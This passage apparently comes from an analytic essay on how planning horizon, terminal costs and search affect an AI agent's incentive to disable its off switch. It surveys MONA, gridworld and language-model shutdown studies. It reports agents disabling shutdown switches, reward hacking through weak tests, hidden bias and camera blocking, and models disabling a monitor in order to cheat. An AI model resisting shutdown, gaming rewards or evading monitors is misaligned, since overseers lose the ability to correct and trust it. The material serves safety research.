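This is 0 at H = 3, 2 at H = 4, 5 at H = 5 and 14 at H = 7. The replanning robot therefore disables the switch whenever H is at least 4, however distant the shutdown was at the start. If the owner intends to switch the robot off after a thousand steps and the goal is farther away than that, a four-step planner ignores the shutdown for more than 990 steps and then disables the switch just in time.

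A penalty for touching the switch must exceed the saving, so it must be above 5 at H = 5 and above 14 at H = 7. A designer who looks only at the first plan would set it too low. At H = 7, disabling the switch saves only 2 in the first plan, so a penalty of 3 is enough to make that plan leave the switch alone. Three steps later, disabling the switch costs 28 plus the penalty of 3, while leaving it alone costs 42, so the robot disables it.

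### When replanning makes no difference

These results depend on the robot being able to act at the last moment. Suppose its last chance to disable the switch comes when k steps remain before shutdown, including the step it would use. The saving is then

$$\frac{(H-k)(H-k-1)}{2}-k$$

With k = 1, this is the earlier formula. With k = 10, the saving is positive only if H is at least 16. A five-step planner misses this chance because, while it can still prevent the shutdown, none of its plans extend beyond it. Replanning restores subgoals that bring a benefit soon after the robot acts, but not those that need early preparation, such as building a second power supply.

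A fixed deadline also prevents the change of plan. If the robot's plans always end at step 5, only two steps remain after it has taken three. Leaving the switch alone then costs 12 and disabling it costs 13, so the robot keeps to its original plan. In general, a planner with an accurate model and a fixed deadline has no reason to change its plan, because the rest of an optimal plan is optimal for the time that remains.

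Carrying out all five actions before replanning is less reliable. The robot then disables the switch if a new plan happens to begin one or two steps before the shutdown.

### An exact terminal cost

With an exact terminal cost, even a one-step planner acts as if its horizon were unlimited. To see why, let $V^*(s)$ be the lowest total cost the robot can achieve after state s, with no limit on the number of steps and a discount rate of γ. Separating the next step from the rest gives the *Bellman equation*:

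$$V^*(s)=\min_a\left[c(s')+\gamma V^*(s')\right],\qquad s'=f(s,a)$$

A planner with H = 1 minimizes $c(s')+\Phi(s')$. If its terminal cost Φ equals $\gamma V^*$, this is the minimization in the Bellman equation, so the planner chooses the same action as one with an unlimited horizon, apart from ties. Because it replans at every step, this holds at every step.

For example, suppose the robot is at distance 7, one step before shutdown, with γ = 0.9. Without a terminal cost, a one-step planner moves, because moving has a cost of 6 and disabling the switch has a cost of 7. With the exact terminal cost, moving has a total cost of 60, because the robot is switched off at distance 6 and keeps adding 6 per step. Disabling the switch has a total cost of about 23, so the planner disables it.

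### An inexact terminal cost

Real estimates have errors. *TD-M(PC)²* (2025), a paper on planners with learned terminal values, gives the standard bound. If the estimate of $V^*$ is never off by more than ε, the total cost of a one-step planner that replans is at most

$$\frac{2\gamma\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}$$

above the optimum. *Learning Off-Policy with Online Planning* (2020) proves a version for longer plans. With a perfect model and a perfect search, its bound becomes

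$$\frac{2\gamma^H\varepsilon}{1-\gamma^H}$$

At γ = 0.99, this is 198 times ε for a one-step planner, 39 times ε for H = 5 and 7 times ε for H = 25. A longer plan depends less on the terminal estimate because the planner calculates more of the future directly. The full bound also includes errors in the world model and the loss from failing to find the best plan. For tasks of a fixed length, *Online Planning with Lookahead Policies* (2019) proves that the loss is at most 2ε times the task length divided by the lookahead length. A planner that looks five steps ahead in a 100-step task therefore loses at most 40ε.

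Such bounds limit how far the planner can depart from long-term behavior, including its response to an off switch. In the example with γ = 0.9, allowing the shutdown costs about 37 more than the best policy, and the one-step bound is 18ε. If the terminal estimate is never off by more than 2, the bound is at most 36, so the robot cannot allow the shutdown. The bound is conservative, and in this state even errors of 20 would not change the robot's choice.

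### What a trainable critic could learn

The critic in LeCun's design is a learned terminal cost, so its effect on shutdown depends on what it has learned about switched-off robots. Suppose it was trained only on runs in which the robot stayed on, and it assigns a switched-off robot the same future cost as a working one at the same distance. It then predicts a future cost of about 13 after shutdown, but the true cost is 60. The estimated cost is 18 for moving and 23 for disabling the switch, so the robot leaves the switch alone.

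The robot leaves the switch alone because the critic underestimates the cost of stopping short of the goal. If the critic later learns from runs in which the robot stopped short and the cost kept accruing, its estimate rises toward 60, and the robot starts disabling the switch once the estimate passes 19.

LeCun recommends abandoning reinforcement learning in favor of model predictive control. He would use reinforcement learning only to adjust the world model or the critic when a plan doesn't produce the predicted outcome. An unexpected shutdown is one such case, so the adjustment could train the robot to resist shutdown without its plans getting longer. If the intrinsic cost stopped accumulating at shutdown, the same training would instead train the critic to assign shutdown a low cost, and the robot might seek it.

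### The turnpike property

Replanning can also produce long-term behavior without any terminal cost, partly because of the *turnpike property*. *Turnpike Properties in Optimal Control* (Faulwasser and Grüne, 2020) reviews this property. In many control problems, optimal plans with different starting points and lengths approach the same steady state, stay near it for most of the plan, and may leave it toward the end. The name comes from a 1958 economics book that compared these plans to long car trips, on which the turnpike is worth taking even if getting on and off adds some distance.

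Formally, for any tolerance, an optimal plan spends at most a fixed number of steps farther than that from the steady state, however long the plan is.

A robot in a corridor has a cost equal to its distance from a charging dock. It starts three steps from the dock, and its plan must end four steps from it. The robot drives to the dock, waits there, and leaves just in time to reach its end point. It is away from the dock on six steps of the plan, whether the plan has 20 steps or 100. If the plan had to end five steps away on the other side, the robot would be away from the dock on seven steps.

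In one of Faulwasser and Grüne's examples, a controller chooses how heavily to fish a fishery. The optimal plans from three different starting populations all bring the fish to the same density and hold it there. Near the end of each plan, the controller fishes harder because the fish that remain have no value in the plan.

Replanning can remove this last phase. With 20-step plans, the corridor robot reaches the dock and never leaves, because its planned departure is always 16 steps away. It stays in the steady state with the lowest cost, as an infinite-horizon planner with the same running cost would. Faulwasser and Grüne report conditions under which replanning generally produces approximately optimal long-run behavior.

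This brings a finite-horizon planner closer to the average-reward agents in Turner and colleagues' result about shutdown. The turnpike property also resembles instrumental convergence, since a highway is useful for reaching many destinations, much as money is useful for many goals. But instrumental convergence is about different goals, while turnpike theorems vary the start, length or end of the plan and keep the running cost fixed, and a different running cost can have a different turnpike.

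A turnpike also needn't give the agent more options. It is the steady state with the lowest running cost, so if being off costs nothing and every other state costs something, the turnpike is the shutdown state. The turnpike property requires that the controller can get close to the turnpike from every starting state under consideration, which a robot can't do if it has been permanently switched off away from the turnpike.

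The resemblance is closer for a planner with LeCun's form of cost, in which the guardrail costs stay the same from task to task and the task cost applies only to the final state. If the turnpike property holds, long plans for different tasks share most of their steps, and the guardrail costs determine where the robot is during those steps.

### Performance guarantees for replanning

Control theorists have also proved bounds on how much a controller loses by replanning over a finite horizon. *On the recursive feasibility and stability of MPC without terminal constraints* (2026) shows that, from starting states in a certain region, the controller's total cost lies between the infinite-horizon optimum and λ times that optimum, where the designer sets λ subject to a minimum. A longer horizon can tighten the bound. *On receding-horizon approximation in time-varying optimal control* (2023) gives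 a way to choose a horizon that, with a suitable terminal penalty, keeps the loss below a chosen level.

Such a guarantee can have the unwelcome effect of ruling out shutdown. If the robot lets its owner switch it off six steps from its goal, it incurs a cost of 6 at every step forever, so its undiscounted total cost is infinite. The optimal infinite-horizon plan disables the switch and has a total cost of 52. A guarantee with λ = 2 would limit the total to 104, so a robot that met it could not allow the shutdown. The replanning robot with H = 5 incurs exactly 52, even though its first plan was to leave the switch alone.

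The implication holds only if the theorem's conditions are met in a model that includes the off switch, and if the cost keeps accumulating after shutdown. A guarantee proved for a model without an off switch does not apply to shutdown.

*Stability and Performance Guarantees for MPC Algorithms without Terminal Constraints* (2011) looks for the shortest horizon that guarantees a given level of performance, in order to reduce computation. For linear systems with quadratic costs, *Suboptimality analysis of receding horizon quadratic control with unknown linear systems* (2023) finds that a moderate horizon can be nearly optimal. It also finds that a one-step horizon may be preferable, depending on how the errors in the model compare with those in the terminal cost.

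### Keeping the horizon short with MONA

A designer can try to keep an agent's horizon short by controlling where its information about the future comes from. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) took this approach with a training method called Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. They trained agents to maximize only the reward for the current step. That reward can include an overseer's approval, based on how useful the overseer expects the action to be later, but the approval must not depend on what actually happens after the action.

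In a planner's terms, a MONA agent has a one-step horizon and a terminal cost that comes from someone else's forecast. This is meant to prevent *multi-step reward hacking*, in which an agent earns a high reward through a series of actions that its designers wouldn't want. Farquhar and colleagues proved that, in their model, a MONA agent has no incentive to influence later states or rewards. It still has an incentive to influence the approval it receives for its current action.

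They tested the method in three environments:

- In a programming task, a language model wrote tests and then code to pass them. With ordinary reinforcement learning, it learned to write tests so simple that bad code could pass. The MONA model scored lower on its own tests but higher on hidden, more thorough ones.
- In a loan task, a language model summarized an application without mentioning nationality, then made a decision from the summary. In the artificial data, nationality always predicted the correct answer. The ordinary model learned to hint at it, for example by describing the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. The MONA model did about as well as possible without using nationality.
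- In Camera Dropbox, a small grid world, an agent had to push one box into a hole. A camera ended the game when it saw this happen, so an agent that blocked the camera could score twice. An agent with a horizon of one step did not learn this trick, and longer horizons made it more likely.

*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports the released results for a neural-network version of the last task. The ordinary agent hacked the reward in 91.5% of cases, while the MONA agent never did and completed the task as intended in 99.9% of cases.

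MONA's main drawback is that the agent learns only strategies whose value the overseer can foresee. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of "Move 37", a brilliant move by the Go program AlphaGo that baffled top players. A MONA agent would be unlikely to learn such a move because an overseer wouldn't have approved of it. Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of the time, which they thought developers could still monitor and correct.

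None of these experiments involved shutdown, but the robot example suggests how MONA might help. With H = 1, disabling the switch costs 1 more than moving, so the robot leaves the switch alone unless the overseer's approval for disabling it exceeds the approval for moving by more than 1. An owner who wants a working off switch has no reason to give such approval.

### When approval brings long-term aims back

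The main objection is that useful approval has to contain the long-term reasoning the agent lacks. Farquhar and colleagues prove that the one-step agent is optimal for the original task if the approval equals the exact long-run value of each action under the original reward. This is the Bellman argument again, and such a robot would disable its switch even though it looks only one step ahead.

So any protection comes from differences between the overseer's approval and that exact value. An overseer who scores actions only by how many cups they will eventually get clean should give a high score to disabling the switch, since a switched-off robot cleans none. An overseer who also cares about keeping control will not, provided they recognize what the robot is doing, but an action such as locking the kitchen door might look harmless to them.

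Mistakes in approval are plausibly less dangerous than mistakes in a reward for outcomes when the overseer judges actions by forecasts. An agent that plans many steps ahead can combine innocent-looking actions to exploit one badly scored outcome, but a MONA agent has no reason to begin such a plan unless the overseer approves of the first step for some other reason. This defense of MONA fails if the approval comes from actual results.

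Farquhar and colleagues tested this failure in the loan task. They had a frozen model make the decision from each summary and used its score as the approval. The agent again learned to hint at nationality, even though it was still optimizing a single step. They describe a range of ways to construct approval, from asking what would help the overseer finish the task personally to playing out the whole task and computing approval from the final reward, which is equivalent to ordinary reinforcement learning. A critic that learns from the costs a robot actually incurs is near the reinforcement learning end.

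Learning to imitate an overseer's judgment may be difficult too. Heath replaced the exact approval in Camera Dropbox with classifiers that estimated whether an action would lead to the intended behavior or to hacking. In the best run, the agent never hacked the reward, but it completed the task as intended only 11.9% of the time. It had trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, so it may not have learned enough to hack.

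Designers can also choose a horizon between one step and the whole task. Farquhar and colleagues expect longer horizons to make agents more capable and reward hacking more likely, but they found no general guarantee of either. In one of their examples, an agent that looks one step ahead earns 91, while an agent that looks two steps ahead earns −91. A short-sighted agent can also set up a hack by accident and then find its remaining steps within its horizon.

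Without a terminal cost, the replanning robot has no reason to disable its switch when its horizon is three steps or fewer. This limit is specific to this robot and switch, and it depends on how much the robot can do in one step. If one action could both disable the switch and bring the robot closer to its goal, even a one-step planner might choose it. Farquhar and colleagues therefore advise making each step too small for the agent to do unacceptable harm within it, and they expect this to be a strong constraint for systems far more capable than people.

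## What experiments and working planners show

The robots in the worked examples know what every action does and always find their best plan. Real agents have to learn what their actions do, and they often fail to find the best plan. Experiments in small simulated environments show how learning agents respond to an off switch, but few of these experiments vary the horizon.

### The off-switch grid

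In *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), Leike, Martic and colleagues put an agent in a warehouse made of square cells. To reach its goal, the agent has to pass through an interruption cell, where it has a 50% chance of getting stuck until the episode ends. The agent loses 1 point on every step, including those it spends stuck. Reaching the goal earns 50 points and ends the episode, which otherwise lasts 100 steps. A button off the direct path disables the interruption.

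*Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026) reuses the grid and lists the direct path as 8 steps and the path via the button as 12. An agent that presses the button always earns 50 − 12 = 38. One that goes straight to the goal earns 42 half the time and −100 the other half, for an average of −29.

Leike and colleagues trained two learning algorithms on this task. A2C learned to press the button, and Rainbow did not. The difference came from how they learned from interruptions, not from the horizon, since both used a discount rate of 0.99. When the agent got stuck, the software replaced its chosen action, "left", with "up". Rainbow learned from the action the software carried out, so it never connected "left" with getting stuck, and it valued the corridor as if nobody would interrupt it. A2C learned from the average results of its own behavior, which included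 the interruptions.

Leike and colleagues had to adjust their implementation of Rainbow to get this result. They also discarded the worst-performing quarter of the 20 training runs for each algorithm, so the experiment is a poor guide to how often such agents learn to press the button.

The grid is small enough to work out what a finite-horizon planner would do from the starting cell:

| Horizon H | Expected total, direct path | Expected total, via the button |
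|---|---|---|
| 7 | −7 | −7 |
| 8 | 17 | −8 |
| 11 | 15.5 | −11 |
| 12 | 15 | 38 |
| 100 | −29 | 38 |

With a horizon of 8 to 11 steps, the planner walks straight to the goal and risks interruption. With 12 or more, it presses the button. Replanning can lower that threshold. For example, if the two paths share their first two steps, the button path has only ten steps left when they separate, so a horizon of ten is enough.

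The condition is simpler for an agent that discounts an infinite future. Pressing the button doubles the chance of reaching the goal but delays arrival by four steps, which multiplies its value by γ⁴. The agent should press the button when γ⁴ is greater than 1/2, so when γ is above about 0.84. Leike and colleagues used a γ of 0.99, which makes γ⁴ about 0.96. Their agents discounted the future so little that the experiment couldn't have revealed any effect of a short horizon.

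### An agent with a discount rate of zero

*Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) uses a later version of the task, a grid in which one tile sends shutdown requests through a channel the designers have approved. Each time the agent crosses that tile, it has a 90% chance of receiving a request. It can ignore the request, or press a button beforehand so that no request arrives.

Hudson trained each type of agent 64 times. With only the approved tile active, they behaved as follows:

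| Agent | Refused a request | Pressed the button | Accepted shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, γ = 0.95 | 86% | 0% | 8% |
| Standard, plus a large reward for shutting down | 83% | 0% | 9% |
| Standard, but unable to refuse | 0% | 80% | 2% |
| Transformed goal, γ = 0 | 0% | 0% | 92% |

The third row is a small example of the problem with narrow guardrails. When Hudson removed the option to refuse, most of the agents detoured to the button instead.

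Hudson changed the reward along with the discount rate, so the last row is weaker evidence for short horizons than it looks. The transformed agent's reward for an action is a prediction of the total it would earn at γ = 0.95 if it refused shutdown, plus a bonus of 8 for accepting. It accepts shutdown because accepting earns it that predicted total plus the bonus. Its one-step choice therefore still depends on a long-range forecast.

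Before the main training, every agent practiced on 512 episodes that contained only refusals. This practice may partly explain the standard agents' low acceptance rates, although refusing was also the best policy for their reward.

### Varying only the horizon

Camera Dropbox, the grid in which blocking a camera lets the agent score twice, is closer to a clean test. Farquhar and colleagues varied the agent's horizon from 1 step to 50, the full length of the game. For each horizon, they calculated the best total over only that many steps and had the agent take the best first action. In the runs without an overseer's approval, the agent is a finite-horizon planner that replans as it goes, with a perfect model and no terminal cost.

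Without approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to get even one box into the hole. At still longer horizons, it could also fit in the extra moves needed to block the camera. The penalty for delay was too small to deter it, because a second box earned another 1 point, while each step subtracted only 0.01 and the game lasted 50 steps.

Farquhar and colleagues then changed the setup so that the agent needed two or three boxes to block the camera. The more boxes it needed, the longer the horizon they could allow without the agent learning to do this. Enlarging the grid didn't help in the same way, because it made both blocking the camera and the intended task take longer.

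A horizon is therefore safe and useful only if it is long enough for the task but too short for the trick. In the off-switch grid, horizons of 8 to 11 steps meet both conditions, if we ignore replanning. A designer can calculate this range when the trick is known. Farquhar and colleagues point out that in practice nobody will know how complex the trick is, so the designer has to guess conservatively.

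The agent disabled a camera that would have ended its run, and the only thing that changed in the experiment was how far ahead the agent looked. However, the experiment used one reward function, and a camera is different from an owner who wants to switch the agent off.

### When a short horizon weakens the guardrail

A safety check also has a horizon, and shortening it can cause harm. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (Balogh, 2026) tests this in a small simulated world where people ask an agent for water and must be served within two steps. Sometimes the water is poisoned. The agent can hand it over anyway, carry on with its own task, or use a step to replace the water.

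Suppose someone has just asked for water, the water is poisoned, and the agent has two steps left. Carrying on with the task harms nobody on the first step, so a check of only the immediate result allows it. But the agent then has one step left and nothing safe to serve. Balogh's full check scores each action by the least harm the agent can still guarantee afterward. Replacing the water scores 1 and carrying on scores 0.2. The check blocks any action that scores below 0.5 when a better one is available, so it blocks carrying on.

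With the full check, the agents caused no avoidable harm in 486 test episodes. When Balogh removed the lookahead, the agents sometimes failed people they could have served safely.

In a planner with LeCun's form of cost, the task cost and the guardrail costs share the same H, so shortening H to keep the planner away from slow routes to power also stops the guardrails from penalizing slow routes to harm. Lee's cart had the same problem, because by the time its planner predicted a violation, the cart could no longer stop. A separate safety check with a longer horizon than the planner's would avoid this conflict, but it would need more computation and depend more on predictions about the distant future.

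### Measuring POWER on a grid

These experiments test particular rewards. POWER, the average over many rewards, is harder to measure, and Clark says researchers have measured power-seeking only at the scale of gridworlds. One tool for this is Harris's POWERplay software (2022).

A three-by-three grid shows how the discount rate matters. The agent can stay where it is or move to a neighboring cell, and each cell's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1. When γ is close to 0, only the next cell counts, and the best of k such numbers averages k/(k + 1). The agent has three options in a corner, four at the middle of an edge and five in the center:

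| Position | POWER, γ near 0 | POWER in the limit γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Corner | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| Middle of an edge | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Center | 0.83 | 0.90 |

In the limit of full patience, the agent's position stops affecting its POWER, since it can always walk to the best of the nine cells. In a large maze, an impatient agent has about equal POWER at any two junctions with the same number of exits, while a patient agent has more POWER at the junction that is closer to the rest of the maze.

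### Planners with learned world models

Engineers already run planners of the kind LeCun describes, such as V-JEPA 2-AC, on physical robots. According to the survey *World Models* (2026), its designers trained one network on more than a million hours of internet video, then used less than 62 hours of unlabeled robot video to teach a second network the effects of actions. The system then planned movements for Franka robot arms without any reward or training on the specific tasks.

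The second network has 300 million parameters. Given an action and the preceding states, it predicts the next video frame's encoding, a list of numbers that summarizes the image. The first network stays fixed while the second learns. The planner uses these predictions in a model predictive control loop (*V-JEPA 2*, 2025).

The planners in *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* and *Causal-JEPA* use similar encodings. They plan at most 25 steps ahead and have no learned terminal value, so they should not favor slow routes to power.

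How such a planner would respond to an off switch depends on what its model predicts. Suppose the cost is the distance between the predicted image and an image of the goal. An arm that has lost power and holds its position looks much like an arm that is waiting, so the planner assigns about the same cost to being off as to waiting in the same position.

Suppose the robot that starts ten steps from its goal and faces shutdown after step 4 is scored only on its final distance from the goal. If its model predicts the shutdown correctly, leaving the switch alone ends at a distance of 6. Disabling the switch uses one step and ends at a distance of 11 − H, where H is the planning horizon in steps. The two plans tie at H = 5, and the robot disables the switch at H = 6.

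If the model learned only from recordings of working arms, it may not predict the shutdown, and the planner then has no incentive to disable the switch. Rainbow also left the button alone without having learned what an interruption does. To test the incentive, an experimenter would have to include shutdowns in the training recordings, check that the model predicts them, and then vary H while keeping the cost fixed.

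### What a limited search misses

Even with an accurate model, a planner can only choose a plan that its search comes across. Suppose a robot has ten possible actions at each step, and a plan to protect the off switch must begin with k particular actions in the right order. If the planner draws N plans at random, the chance that at least one begins this way is

$$1-\left(1-10^{-k}\right)^N$$

The second column below uses 800 plans. The third uses 1,500, the number that the planner in *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* would try if its 30 rounds of 50 candidates were all independent.

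| Particular actions needed, k | Chance with 800 plans | Chance with 1,500 plans |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.9997 | Over 0.9999 |
| 3 | 0.55 | 0.78 |
| 4 | 0.08 | 0.14 |
| 6 | 0.0008 | 0.0015 |

If a scheme the planner would probably find took three more actions, the planner would be very unlikely to find it. It might lock the kitchen door, if that takes two or three actions, but miss a more elaborate scheme that fits easily within its horizon. For such schemes, the limit on search can matter more than the horizon H.

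But this protection is fragile, because practical planners rarely sample blindly. Many keep the best plans from one round and draw similar ones in the next. Suppose each of the six correct actions lowers the cost a little by itself. Among 800 random plans, there is a 64% chance that at least one has four or more of the six. If the next round keeps four correct actions and varies the other two, at least one of another 800 plans will almost certainly have all six.

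If the cost doesn't improve until all six actions are in place, as when a robot has to enter a six-digit code, the incomplete plans all score the same and their scores can't guide refinement. Planners that follow the slope of the cost have a similar problem. Moving a gripper slightly closer to a switch doesn't change the cost until the gripper touches the switch, unless the learned model happens to smooth out the jump.

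Planning at several levels removes much of the difficulty. If the robot has already learned "enter the code" as a single large action, the top-level search needs only one correct choice out of ten, and 800 samples will practically always include it.

The protection also weakens the longer the opportunity stays open. A robot that replans every half second draws 800 new plans each time. Over 1,000 rounds, or a little over eight minutes, the chance of finding the six-action scheme at least once rises from 0.0008 in a single round to 0.55. To finish the scheme, the planner would have to carry it over from one round to the next, but reusing the previous plan as a starting point is an obvious way to save computation.

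A weak search makes complicated resistance less likely but doesn't remove the incentive for it. More computing power or a better library of learned actions could make such resistance more likely even if the cost function and horizon stay the same.

### Language models and shutdown

Most recent shutdown experiments involve language-model agents, which don't usually choose actions by adding up an explicit cost over H predicted states. So an experimenter can't lengthen such an agent's horizon by changing one number, or look up the score it gives to being switched off.

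Experiments with language models can still show how easily a test misleads. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) gave four language models a text version of the off-switch grid, limited them to 50 steps, and did not explain the symbols. On the safety score, which counts only uninterrupted episodes, Qwen3-235B-Thinking averaged 41.27, close to the 42 points for walking straight to the goal and above the 38 for pressing the button first.

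The model's reasoning shows that it mistook the letter I, which marks the interruption cell, for an item to collect. After getting stuck there, it concluded that it must have picked the item up. Çağatan and Zhao therefore attribute its high score and apparent good behavior to misunderstanding.

*Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) cites experiments by Schlatter and colleagues in which some other language models interfered with a shutdown mechanism while trying to finish a task. This behavior resembles that of Russell's coffee robot, but it doesn't by itself show that the models compared the value of finishing with the value of being off.

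The review *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) found two studies of self-preservation and judged their support for it weak but positive. One tested 16 models in crises where a harmful action was the only way to preserve the goal, so the models may just have been solving the immediate problem. In the other, the behavior became much less common when the experimenters removed explicit information about the threat to the model's values. Neither study examined resource acquisition or steps taken long before a threat, the behaviors for which a planner's horizon should matter most.

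Hudson also tested language models and found that the wording of the goal made a large difference. Hudson gave three models coding tasks that they could pass only by cheating, told them to cheat, and warned them that a monitor would stop their code from running if it caught them. When given a command to disable the monitor, the models used it in 73% of cases on average, ranging from 33% for one model to 100% for another. When Hudson instead told them to act as though they would disable the monitor, but without doing so, the average fell to 1%.
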